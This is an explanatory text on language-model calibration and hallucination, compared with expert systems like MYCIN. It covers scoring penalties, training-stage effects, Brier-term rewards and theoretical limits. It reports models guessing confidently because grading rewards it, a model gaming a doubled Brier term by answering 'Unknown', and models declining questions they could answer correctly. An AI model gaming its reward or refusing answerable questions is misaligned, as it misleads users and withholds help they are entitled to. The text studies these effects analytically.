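Newer models differ widely in how often they give wrong answers without qualification. In the tests by Şenol and colleagues described earlier, GPT-5.4-mini did so nearly six times as often as Claude 4.5 Haiku, although that comparison does not isolate the effect of reasoning training.

This failure looks like MYCIN's in the cholera case, but its cause is mostly different. MYCIN lacked the knowledge to produce the right warning. A language model's training data usually covers the danger of fluid loss in cholera, and the model can write that a question is unanswerable. When it answers such a question anyway, it has failed to use abilities it already has, and different training may help.

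The mechanism is the same when the necessary fact was never in the training data. When a model without a search tool is asked about an event after its training ended, it is in the same position as MYCIN with a patient who had Legionnaires' disease. The model may recognise from a date in the question that it lacks the information, but without such a clue, it can only answer from what it already has.

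### What does not recur

Physicians assigned the confidence numbers in MYCIN's rules by hand, so a doctor who disagreed with one could find it and propose another. A user who disagrees with a language model's 90% confidence has no single number to correct, because that confidence results from training on far more text than any team could review.

Narrow coverage has largely disappeared too. The Leeds program chose among seven diagnoses, while a single language model can answer questions on subjects from law to software. This breadth makes a model much less likely to make absurd mistakes such as diagnosing measles in a rusty car. But users of an expert system could learn which subjects it covered. A language model has gaps in every subject, so users can't avoid them by keeping to a list of approved topics.

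Unlike MYCIN, a language model with a search tool can look up an article about a newly discovered bacterium. Searching fills many gaps in the model's knowledge, but it may find the same evidence repeated in several articles. Metales and colleagues examined 200,000 English news articles and found that 18.9% were near-copies of an article from another outlet.

A program can remove some of these copies before the model sees them. In a test with false claims inserted into real articles, showing phi4 only one report from each group of copies reduced the share of false claims it accepted from around 60% to 9%. This works only if a person or program notices that the reports are related, as with the merging of related findings in Warner's heart program. The program that compared wording detected 92% of lightly edited reprints but none of the 200 articles that a language model had rewritten. A second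 method, which compared the names in the articles, recognised most rewritten copies but only 17% of real news articles that drew on the same source in less obvious ways.

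## What training and scoring can change

Language models sometimes answer questions that they could have recognised as unanswerable. If this results from how developers train and score them, then poor calibration is an engineering problem that developers can fix by changing what they reward.

### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Under this grading a model should always guess, because even a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average and declining earns nothing. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that this is a major reason why models still state falsehoods confidently. Only one of the ten widely used tests they examined gave any credit for admitting uncertainty. Even under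 that test's instructions, "I don't know" could score 3 or 4 out of 10, while a fair answer containing false statements could score 5 or 6.

On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong. The newer GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and declined to answer the rest. A leaderboard that counts only right answers would rank o4-mini above GPT-5-mini, although o4-mini made almost four times as many errors.

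A test can discourage guessing by taking away L points for each wrong answer. If the chance of being right is p, answering then earns on average

p − (1 − p) × L

This is more than the zero points for declining only if

p > L / (1 + L)

If a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 3 and declining scores 0, the threshold for answering is 75% confidence. At 80% confidence, the expected score from answering is 0.8 − (0.2 × 3) = 0.2 points. At 70%, it is 0.7 − (0.3 × 3) = −0.2, so the model should decline. This is Chow's rule in different units, since with a penalty of L, a wrong answer scores 1 + L points less than a right one, and declining scores 1 point less.

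Error penalties predate Kalai and colleagues, who propose stating the penalty in the question because the right confidence threshold for answering depends on how much harm a mistake would do. A made-up meaning for an acronym usually does less harm than a false weight limit for a lift. Stating the penalty also removes the reason for caution when guessing is harmless. When the researchers told both OpenAI models that only right answers counted, GPT-5-mini almost stopped declining to answer and got 21.8% right, ahead of o4-mini's 20.2%.

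### A test on four frontier models

Kalai and colleagues then asked whether stated penalties would encourage developers to adopt a simple method for reducing errors. The model answers each question twice and judges whether the two answers are consistent. If they are, it gives the first one; otherwise, it answers that it doesn't know. The researchers first tried this method on SimpleQA without mentioning any scoring. The shares of wrong answers below are calculated from their published scores.

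| Model | Right | Wrong | Right, with check | Wrong, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 61% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 42% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 36% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 34% | 20% |

The check removed between a third and two-thirds of the errors but also lowered every model's accuracy, so a developer competing on accuracy would leave it out. With a penalty of 3 for each error, however, the check raises Gemini 3 Pro's score per 100 questions from 71 − (3 × 28) = −13 to 61 − (3 × 9) = 34.

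Next, the researchers stated the scoring in each prompt, using penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9. The check now improved every model's score at every penalty. At a penalty of 1, for example, it raised GPT-5's score from 18 to 30 points per 100 questions and Claude Opus 4.5's from 14 to 17. The improvement at a penalty of 0 is less striking because the check was different. Declining could not raise a score there, so the model picked the better of its two answers instead.

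Stating the penalty helped even without the check. At a penalty of 1, it raised Grok 4's score from 2 to 22. With one exception, the models also declined to answer more often as the penalty rose, but still not often enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the check, so a program that always declined would have scored higher.

The experiment shows that stated penalties would reward a developer for adopting the check, but not that developers would respond or that a model trained under such scoring would become better calibrated. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that users rarely say how confident a model should be before it answers.

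### The incentives on expert-system builders

Right-or-wrong grading is older than language models. In the British trial of the abdominal-pain program, doctors got no credit for leaving a case undiagnosed.

Specialists rated only MYCIN's prescriptions, so its builders had a reason to match good medical practice but little reason to make the certainty factors accurate. Pathfinder's evaluation weighted errors by their harm, which is closer to what Kalai and colleagues recommend, but it also measured the program against a specialist's judgment.

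A flawed score probably harms a language model more than it harmed an expert system. MYCIN's team changed its rules by hand and could refuse a change that improved a score but made no medical sense. Training automatically adjusts billions of numbers in a language model to increase a reward, so if guessing increases that reward, the model will tend to guess more.

### How each stage of training affects calibration

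Developers usually turn a base model into an assistant with some combination of three methods:

- In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to predict the words of example answers.
- In preference training, it learns from pairs of answers, and the training makes the preferred answer more probable relative to the other.
- In reinforcement learning, it writes its own answers, and the training makes those with high rewards more probable. In mathematics, the reward is often 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

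Predicting the next token encourages calibration because the training penalty is a proper scoring rule. Suppose a base model puts 70% on its favourite answer to each of many questions, counting all the ways of wording it, but only 60% of those answers are right. Lowering the 70% towards 60% would reduce the penalty. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) argues that training will make such easy improvements if the model can predict, before it starts writing, how likely it is to give each answer.

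The researchers tested this in more than 650 experiments, using models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They drew 50 answers to each question and measured the model's confidence as the share that agreed with the most common answer. Nearly all the base models, including the smallest, were well calibrated when they answered directly. Many of the models trained as assistants were overconfident. Base models also lost their calibration when they reasoned step by step about mathematics, because they could not predict their answers in advance. They were underconfident on school-level problems, where the most common answer was almost always right but often only a modest share of the 50 answers agreed with it.

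OpenAI reported in 2023 that GPT-4 was well calibrated as a base model and less so after further training. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) cites this result as evidence that further training can harm calibration even when it improves accuracy.

In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) asked a version of Llama 3.1 8B the same 22,267 factual questions after each training stage. They counted an answer as confident if its tokens had an average probability of at least 95%. The counts of right answers below are calculated from their percentages.

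| Stage | Confident and right | Confident and wrong | Share of confident answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 1,445 | 63 | 4% |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 2,950 | 258 | 8% |
| After preference training | 4,741 | 621 | 12% |
| After reinforcement learning | 5,482 | 852 | 13% |

Huang and colleagues emphasise that confident errors increased more than thirteenfold. But confident correct answers also became almost four times as common, so the risk that a confident answer was wrong roughly tripled. That still makes confidence much less useful for deciding which answers to check.

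When Huang and colleagues again asked the questions that the assistants had confidently answered wrong, the assistants repeated the same false answer for 68% of them. A consistency check like the one in Kalai's test would therefore also miss most of these errors. However, a version of preference training that capped the margin between preferred and rejected answers reduced confident errors in another model, Mistral 7B, by up to 35%.

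Supervised fine-tuning made confident errors more common in that Llama model, but it can also improve calibration. In *Know When You're Wrong*, Xie, Liu and Yao (2026) trained copies of Qwen3-4B on the same data with each of the three methods. The average calibration error fell from 16.3% to 3.4% with supervised fine-tuning, 11.7% with preference training and 13.5% with reinforcement learning.

Xie and colleagues conclude that the last two methods damage confidence, but in their experiment the calibration error fell slightly under both. The original model had already been through reinforcement learning, so the experiment is better evidence that supervised fine-tuning can repair a model after reinforcement learning than that reinforcement learning does harm. The training data also included examples in which the model judged its own answers to the kinds of question used in the test. General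 example conversations, like those used for the Llama model, do not directly train a model to judge its own answers.

The repair made the confidence figures much more useful. Xie and colleagues had the model look up documents whenever its confidence in an answer to a trivia question fell below a threshold. When they raised the threshold from 10% to 90%, the share of questions the original model searched for rose only from 25% to 31%, while the repaired model's share rose from 2% to 84%. At a threshold of 70%, the repaired model searched for 58% of the questions and achieved 95% of the accuracy gain it would have got from searching for all of them.

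### Adding a Brier term to the reward

Temperature scaling adjusts a network's probabilities after training. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, instead changed the reward during reinforcement learning. Their model writes an answer and then a confidence q between 0 and 1. If c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

c − (q − c)²

The second part is the Brier score. A right answer given with 90% confidence earns 0.99. A wrong answer loses 0.81 if given with 90% confidence, but only 0.01 if given with 10% confidence.

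A model could make its confidence perfectly accurate by giving an absurd answer and stating 0%. The reward for right answers prevents this from paying. If an answer has probability p of being right and the model states q = p, the expected reward is

p − p(1 − p) = p²

An answer with a 60% chance of being right scores 0.36 on average, while an answer that is sure to be wrong scores 0. The model therefore scores highest by giving its most probable answer and stating its true confidence.

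Damani and colleagues trained a base model with 7 billion parameters on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed one or both of the necessary paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions, so that the model would often have reason to doubt its answer. They then tested the model on HotpotQA and six other question sets, from trivia to graduate-level science.

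| Model | Accuracy, HotpotQA | Calibration error, HotpotQA | Accuracy, other sets | Calibration error, other sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.7% | 53% | 53.3% | 40% |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 37% | 53.9% | 46% |
| Right-or-wrong reward, with a separate model to estimate confidence | 63.0% | 7% | 53.9% | 24% |
| Reward with Brier term | 62.1% | 3% | 56.2% | 21% |

Training with the Brier term nearly eliminated the calibration error on HotpotQA and lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. Prompting the model trained with the right-or-wrong reward to reason about its uncertainty reduced its calibration error only from 37% to 34%. The separate model did almost as well as the Brier term, but it requires running a second large network.

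### Choosing the reward

The size of the Brier term matters. If a developer doubles it, the expected reward for an honest answer becomes

p − 2p(1 − p) = p(2p − 1)

This is negative whenever p is below 50%, so on those questions the model scores higher by writing "Unknown" with 0% confidence, even though the grader marks "Unknown" wrong.

Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, showed that this happens in practice. They trained a 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5 with several rewards, on a version of HotpotQA with missing paragraphs and on a set of mathematics problems called DeepMath. Its accuracy was:

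| Reward | HotpotQA, easy | HotpotQA, hard | DeepMath, easy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right or wrong only | 63% | 21% | 53% |
| Brier term only | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Right or wrong, plus Brier term | 63% | 20% | 51% |
| Right or wrong, plus double Brier term | 53% | 10% | 0% |
| Hybrid of Brier and logarithmic scores | 61% | 19% | 33% |

With the double term, the model lost the largest share of its right answers on the hard questions, where its chance of being right was lowest. The double term did no noticeable harm on another set of mathematics problems, so a developer who tested only on those could easily miss the problem. The hybrid reward penalises confident errors much more heavily. In theory, its optimum should not encourage giving up, but training with it still lowered accuracy on the easy DeepMath problems from 53% to 33%.

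Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) offer a possible reason in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*. They argue that changes to the network that would improve accuracy conflict with those that would improve calibration, and they train the two separately. This need not contradict Damani's proof, which concerns which behaviour earns the highest reward, not how training reaches it.

Other parts of a reward may matter more than the Brier term. *Cross-Question Reliable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) combined it with a reward for answering as many questions as possible while keeping errors below a set rate. Removing the Brier term did little or no harm on mathematics problems, while removing the other reward did the most harm. A model that must choose which questions to answer needs to rank them correctly, which the Brier term alone did not ensure.

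Training can also make written confidence less fine-grained. *CALIBER* (2026) describes models whose confidence before reasoning collapsed to a handful of values early in training and never recovered. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) proposes reading confidence from the relative probability of two reserved tokens instead of from a written number. Training can then adjust that probability directly, without the model first having to produce a better number by chance.

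### Excessive abstention and poor transfer

Developers can also reward a model for declining to answer. A common scheme gives 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for declining. *TIAR* (2026) notes that this fixes the threshold for answering at a 50% chance of being right. If declining earns r instead of 0, the threshold becomes (1 + r) / 2. In principle, a developer could choose any threshold by changing r.

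In practice, adjusting the reward for declining gives little control over how often a model declines. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) tests five values of this reward, r. At −1, where declining earned no more than a wrong answer, the models answered nearly everything. At −0.9, a model should decline only if its chance of being right is below 5%, but the share of questions answered dropped abruptly. Raising r further, up to 0, left the models within a narrow range instead of making them steadily more cautious.

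One reason a model can get stuck declining every question is that a widely used form of reinforcement learning compares several answers to the same question. If the model declines every time, all the rewards are equal, so training doesn't push it to start answering again. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) presents its theory of such collapses as a caveat to Kalai's programme of penalising errors. The paper favours training the model to answer and report its confidence, as Damani and colleagues did, so that a separate rule can determine when to withhold the answer.

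Models that decline too often withhold answers they could have given correctly. In *CalibraRL*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) sampled more responses to questions on which Llama 3 8B had said "I don't know". When the model did answer some of these questions, it was right more than half the time. Their method rewards declining only if most of the model's other answers to the same question are wrong, and adds a Brier penalty for misplaced confidence. It reduced calibration error by an average of 31% across two models and three sets of questions.

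Training a model to follow a threshold in the prompt has had little success. In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026), raising the requested threshold from 65% to 85% took only 2 percentage points off the share of trivia questions answered. Making the reward depend on the threshold did not consistently improve the results.

Calibration learned on one kind of question also transfers only partly to others. In Damani's experiment, the calibration error rose from 3% on HotpotQA to 21% on the other sets. That was much lower than the 46% under the right-or-wrong reward, but still far too high for anyone relying on individual confidence figures. A model trained on mathematics with the Brier term had an error of 10% on mathematics and 25% elsewhere. Giving it example analyses of uncertainty before the reinforcement learning reduced the error elsewhere to 18%, but accuracy there fell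 from 51% to 44%, below that of the untrained base model.

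## Limits that better training does not remove

A model cannot learn a birthday that is missing from its training data, whatever reward is used in training. Researchers have proved several results about limits of this kind, some of them decades before language models.

### Facts that appear only once

Kalai and colleagues proved that a base model will produce some falsehoods even if every statement in its training data is true. Their proof links a model's ability to write true statements to its ability to recognise them.

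Imagine a test in which half the statements are true ones from the same source as the training data, and half are false ones picked at random. A language model can take this test without further training. It counts a statement as true if it gives that statement a probability above a cutoff, which is 1 divided by the number of possible false statements. The share of false statements among those the model writes is then at least

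2 × (share of the test it gets wrong) − (number of true statements / number of false ones) − δ

The ratio in the middle term is tiny for birthdays because each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration as the gap between the total probability the model gives to statements above the cutoff and how often those statements occur in real text.

The model fails the test if it gives a false statement a probability above the cutoff or a true statement a probability below it. In the first case, it will sometimes write the false statement. In the second, the probability missing from the true statement must have gone to other statements. If the model is calibrated, that probability cannot have gone to statements above the cutoff, and the true statements below the cutoff are too few to hold much of it, so most of it has gone to false ones.

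Better models can avoid some of these failures. Language models of the 1980s predicted each word from the previous two. To complete "She lost it and was completely out of", they had only "out of" to go on, which doesn't indicate whether "her mind" or "his mind" should follow. Modern networks use the whole sentence, including "She". But birthdays follow no pattern, so a model cannot work out one it has not seen.

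Kalai and colleagues proved that if 20% of the birthday facts in the training data appear exactly once, a base model will get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The proof uses Alan Turing's method for estimating how much is missing from a sample. If a birdwatcher has recorded 100 birds, and 20 of them belong to species recorded only once, the next bird has about a 20% chance of being a new species. Similarly, about 20% of further birthday statements from the same source will be about people whose birthdays the model has never seen.

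Nothing in the training data depends on those missing dates, so the proof works as if they were drawn at random after training. Whatever the model has learned, it will then get about half of the true-or-false questions about these people wrong, and doubling that half gives the full 20%.

The exact bound is slightly lower because it subtracts δ, an allowance for chance variation in the sample, and about half a percentage point for the ratio of true to false statements. If δ is zero, the bound is about 19% with a billion training examples and about 8% with a million. The bound is also close to the best possible, since a simple program that memorises every date it has seen and guesses the others at random makes errors at almost the same rate.

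The theorem assumes that people ask about birthdays in the same proportions as the training data mention them. It fits with models rarely getting capital cities wrong, since capitals appear many times in the data. The theorem does not explain why models invent books and articles, because most publications are mentioned in several places. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a network stores titles less reliably than a database does, a fault that better models could reduce.

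### Calibrated text and calibrated answers

The calibration in this theorem concerns the probabilities that a model gives to pieces of text, not the model's confidence in its answers.

Suppose a base model has never seen Ann's birthday and gives each date a probability of 1/365. Those probabilities are well calibrated, but to answer, the model has to pick one date, and it will be wrong 364 times out of 365. If it added that it was 0.3% confident, that figure would be accurate.

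The model could also avoid a falsehood by replying "I don't know". But if real text about people like Ann usually gives a date, a model that always declines predicts that text poorly, and δ is large. A model can therefore be badly calibrated as a predictor of text even if the confidence it reports to users is perfectly calibrated.

For this reason, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argued in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), an earlier version of the paper, that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models. They describe a system that never hallucinates because it answers a fixed set of questions from a database, does arithmetic with a calculator and replies "I don't know" to everything else. The later version attributes hallucination to training objectives and evaluation incentives "rather than an inherent LLM deficiency".

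A model can avoid stating falsehoods by declining to answer, but the user still does not learn when Ann was born. A search tool can find the date if someone has published it. Otherwise, training can at most produce a model that recognises it lacks the date and reports this.

### Why a forecaster must expect to be calibrated

Dawid (1982), in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*, studied a weather forecaster who learns each day's outcome before making the next forecast. He assumed the forecaster is coherent, meaning that every forecast comes from one probability distribution over everything that might happen, updated as evidence comes in. He proved such a forecaster must be certain of being well calibrated in the long run.

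Suppose that every evening the forecaster names a temperature that the next day's maximum has an even chance of exceeding. According to the forecaster's own probabilities, the results should look like tosses of a fair coin. If the maximum exceeds the named temperature on 80 of the first 100 days, most people would conclude that the forecasts are too low, since a fair coin has less than one chance in a billion of giving 80 or more heads. The coherent forecaster must still treat the result as a fluke and give an even chance again on day 101.

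A coherent forecaster also cannot fix miscalibration by adjusting each new forecast to match the past record. Suppose the events that the forecaster puts at 30% happen only 20% of the time. The forecaster already knew this record when arriving at the next 30%, so changing it to 20% would give the same event two probabilities on the same evidence. Dawid thought a rational person should leave some room for being miscalibrated, and the result made him less confident that coherence is always the right standard.

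The theorem describes only what the forecaster expects, so it does not show that the forecasts will be calibrated. Dawid also pointed out that the problem is harmless for a human-built program, such as one for medical diagnosis, because its users treat it as provisional and change or discard it when its predictions conflict with the results. Temperature scaling is a correction of this kind, which a developer makes from outside the network.

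The theorem also depends on feedback, which a language model usually doesn't get between one user's question and the next. In *A Subjectivist View of Calibration*, Kadane and Lichtenstein (1982) found that without feedback, people who assess a set of similar events expect to be calibrated only if they regard the events as independent. Someone who suspects that one misconception underlies many of their answers can therefore doubt their calibration without contradicting themselves.

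### A sequence that defeats any fixed method

Dawid doubted that any coherent forecaster would be calibrated whatever happened, but he did not rule it out. Oakes (1985) proved in *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist* that no such forecaster exists.

A simple version of the argument applies to any method that always gives the same forecast after the same history. If it rains on every day when the forecast is below 50% and on no other days, the method is badly calibrated. Oakes used a rule under which the chance of rain depends on the forecast but never equals it.

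A fixed forecasting method can fail in this way even if the weather does not respond to its forecasts. Anyone with a copy of the method could write out in advance the whole sequence of wet and dry days on which it fails, and so predict that sequence perfectly. Oakes's result means that every fixed method fails on some sequence, but not that real weather follows such a sequence.

### Calibration without knowledge

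Foster and Vohra (1998) showed in *Asymptotic Calibration* that a forecaster can avoid Oakes's result by picking forecasts partly at random. Such a forecaster can be calibrated in the long run on every sequence, even if an opponent who knows the method chooses the weather, provided the opponent cannot see the latest random choice.

For example, suppose the forecaster tosses a coin each day to choose between 49% and 51%. The opponent can no longer make it rain only after the lower forecast, and over time the share of rainy days will be about the same after each forecast. If that share is near 50%, the forecaster is nearly calibrated. If it rises, the forecaster can move to a higher pair of forecasts.

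*Calibration* (Foster and Vohra, 2011) gives a short proof that treats forecasting as a game against an opponent. Suppose the forecaster may use only multiples of 1/k, such as whole percentages. A forecaster who knew the opponent's strategy could work out the chance of rain each day and round it to the nearest permitted number. Over enough days, this would keep the average squared gap between forecasts and frequencies below 1/k. The minimax theorem from game theory then guarantees that some randomised method does equally well whatever strategy the opponent uses.

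Under this version of the proof, the method may need far more than k³ days to work, and k³ is a million when forecasts are whole percentages. Other methods are faster, but Gupta and Ramdas (2022) proved in *Faster online calibration without randomization* that the best rate such methods can guarantee in general is the usual one, at which halving the error takes four times as many forecasts.

A forecaster who knows nothing about the weather can therefore become better calibrated than one who knows a lot. Suppose dry and wet days alternate, and a forecaster says 10% before every dry day and 90% before every wet one. This forecaster is not perfectly calibrated, because rain always follows the 90% forecasts, but has a better Brier score (0.01) than a perfectly calibrated forecaster who always says 50% (0.25).

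Stricter tests can catch this particular trick, for example by separately checking the days that follow a dry day, on which it always rains. But Foster and Vohra report that a randomised forecaster can also pass every check of this kind that a computer could carry out. Alvaro Sandroni proved more generally that if a test gives a result after a fixed number of days and nearly always passes a forecaster who knows the true probabilities, someone who knows nothing can nearly always pass it too.

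These results show that good calibration alone is not evidence of knowledge. In *Calibeating*, Foster and Hart recommend testing forecasters by the Brier score instead, since it also rewards discrimination. The results do not imply that a well-calibrated language model lacks knowledge, because the randomised methods rely on a long series of outcomes, and a model answering exam questions is given none.

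Calibration still has practical value. According to *U-Calibration (2023)*, people who act on calibrated forecasts are guaranteed to do about as well in the long run as if they had always taken the single action that was best in hindsight, whatever they stand to gain or lose. A forecaster who only minimises the Brier score cannot guarantee this for everyone.

### Possibilities that nobody has considered

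Dawid's forecaster needs a probability for everything that might happen. In a comment printed with Dawid's article, the statistician Joseph Kadane objected that this would mean anticipating all future data and discoveries, including new theories of the weather, which no human could do.

Economists face the same problem when they study contracts. Someone who hires a builder may not consider that city regulations could forbid the planned driveway. *Unawareness* (Schipper, 2014) distinguishes this from an ordinary lack of information, in which a person has thought of the possibilities but does not know which is true.

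In *Standard State-Space Models Preclude Unawareness* (1998), Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini asked whether the usual mathematical model of knowledge can describe a person who is unaware of something. The model lists every possible state of the world. A person knows a statement if it is true in all the states they consider possible.

In their example, a dog barks if a man breaks into the house, and a cat howls if a strange dog gets in. If neither intruder comes, the night is quiet. Sherlock Holmes infers from the silence that there was no intruder, but Watson does not notice the silence and rules nothing out.

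| What happened | What Watson hears | What Watson considers possible |
|---|---|---|
| A man broke in | Barking | A man |
| A dog got in | Howling | A dog |
| Nobody came | Nothing | A man, a dog or nobody |

On the quiet night, Watson does not know that a man broke in. He also does not know that he doesn't know it, because in one of the states he considers possible, a man broke in and he knows it. Several economists had suggested that this double ignorance could represent unawareness.

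But the model then makes Watson aware of his own unawareness, which is impossible. He is unaware of a break-in by a man exactly when nobody came, so in the model "Watson is unaware of a break-in by a man" and "nobody came" are the same event. Watson never knows that nobody came, and in every state he knows that he doesn't know it, so he is aware of that event.

Dekel and colleagues showed that the problem is general. They set three requirements for unawareness:

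1. People who are unaware of something do not know it, and do not know that they don't know it.
2. Nobody knows that they are unaware of a specific thing.
3. People who are unaware of something are also unaware of being unaware of it.

Standard models also assume that people know whatever is true in every state. Suppose Watson is unaware of X. The third requirement implies that he is unaware of being unaware of X. The first then implies that he does not know that he doesn't know he is unaware of X. But the second implies that "Watson doesn't know he is unaware of X" is true in every state, so he must know it. This is a contradiction, so nobody in such a model can be unaware of anything.

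The result depends on applying the three requirements in every state of the model. Fritz and Lederman (2015), in *Standard State Space Models of Unawareness*, reply that some states only describe what a person imagines, and that the requirements need not hold there. If the requirements are dropped in those states, a standard model with three states can contain an unaware person. They then prove a different impossibility result, which assumes that anyone aware of "A and B" is also aware of A and of B. They doubt that this assumption holds for every kind of awareness.

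Other researchers have built richer models to represent unawareness. In Schipper's example, the owner of a firm is aware of a possible lawsuit, but a potential buyer is not. An economist can model this by listing separately the possibilities each of them has in mind. However, the economist must already have thought of the lawsuit, and Schipper notes that showing the buyer such a model would make the buyer aware of it too.

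The dispute over the requirements makes little practical difference to a diagnosis program with a fixed list of diseases. Whichever side is right, the program gives no probability to a disease that isn't on the list.

### What "none of the above" can do

Dekel and colleagues accept that people can know that they are unaware of something, as long as they do not know what it is. A program can represent this with an entry for "none of the above".

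Turing's method offers one way to estimate the probability of "other". If 30 of the last 1,000 patients each had a disease that no other patient in the records had, there is about a 3% chance that the next patient's disease will be new to the records. This partly answers Szolovits's objection that there is no obvious way to say how common "other" is. The method works only if future patients resemble past ones and doctors eventually identified the rare diseases correctly.

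The method does not specify which symptoms an unlisted disease would cause, which was the other half of Szolovits's objection. Suppose a patient has symptoms that appear in only 1% of people with the listed diseases. If half of all people with unlisted diseases have these symptoms, the probability of "none of the above" rises from 3% to 61%. It rises to only 13% if 5% of them do, and nobody has the data to choose between these two assumptions.

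Past records also give no warning of a disease that has yet to appear. Dekel and colleagues give the example of a doctor who, fifty years before they wrote, was unaware that AIDS was possible. If someone had asked her what AIDS was, she would have known that she didn't know. She was unaware in the sense that she had never thought such a disease could exist.

Tests that ask a language model about invented people resemble the question about AIDS, because the unfamiliar name is a clue that the model lacks the information. When a patient has a disease that nobody has described, there is no such clue. A language model can write that a case may be something new, because it is not limited to a fixed list of diagnoses. But this is useful only if it writes it about the right patients, and its training data contain no examples of the disease.

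### Must language models hallucinate?

*A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models (2025)* describes theorems from 2024 that are often cited as proof that hallucination is inevitable. According to these theorems, any language model that a computer can run will hallucinate on some computable set of questions and correct answers.

Such a set is easy to construct with the trick that defeats a fixed weather forecaster, which is to look up the model's answer to each question and declare a different answer correct. The theorem therefore shows that no model can be right about every conceivable world, but it does not show how often a model will be wrong about the real one.

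The theorem also makes little allowance for models that decline to answer. *Theoretical Foundations and Mitigation of Hallucination in Large Language Models (2025)* notes that a model's failures become hallucinations when the model "still produces an answer". The database-and-calculator system that Kalai and colleagues describe avoids hallucinations by declining to answer.

That system achieves its reliability by answering very few questions. *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability (2026)* points out that a model can avoid all hallucinations by declining every question, so what matters is how many it can be guaranteed to answer correctly without ever hallucinating. Kalai and colleagues found a similar trade-off in text generation: for broad classes of languages, a model that goes beyond its training examples must either produce some invalid statements or fail to produce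 the full range of valid ones.

*On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models* (2025) also proves less than its title suggests. It shows that, under certain conditions, a model that combines several internal predictions becomes more confident than those predictions justify. One version of the theorem requires the predictions to disagree about the token that comes next, and the effect disappears if they agree. An overconfident answer may still be correct, as the paper notes.

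Vandeventer, Imrem and Wild (2026) argue in *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* that a language model has "no natural way to enter" a state of abstention, because a model trained to continue text does not decline by default. The paper comes from Duo Dimensio, a company developing an alternative kind of model.

This is a reasonable description of a base model, but "I don't know" is also text, and further training can make a model more likely to write it. Claude 3.5 Haiku seems to decline to answer by default unless a familiar name overrides this. Vandeventer and colleagues accept that developers can calibrate a language model from outside, for example with temperature scaling. They object that a model built for numerical data could be calibrated from the start. That is a reason to prefer another design, but it does not make abstention impossible for a language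 model.

Their argument about lost information is stronger. If a report says only that an insurer's losses were worse than expected, no language model of any size can recover the exact figures from it, and neither can a human reader or a specialised numerical model given only the report. Someone has to supply the original figures, and for small tasks a user can put them in the prompt.
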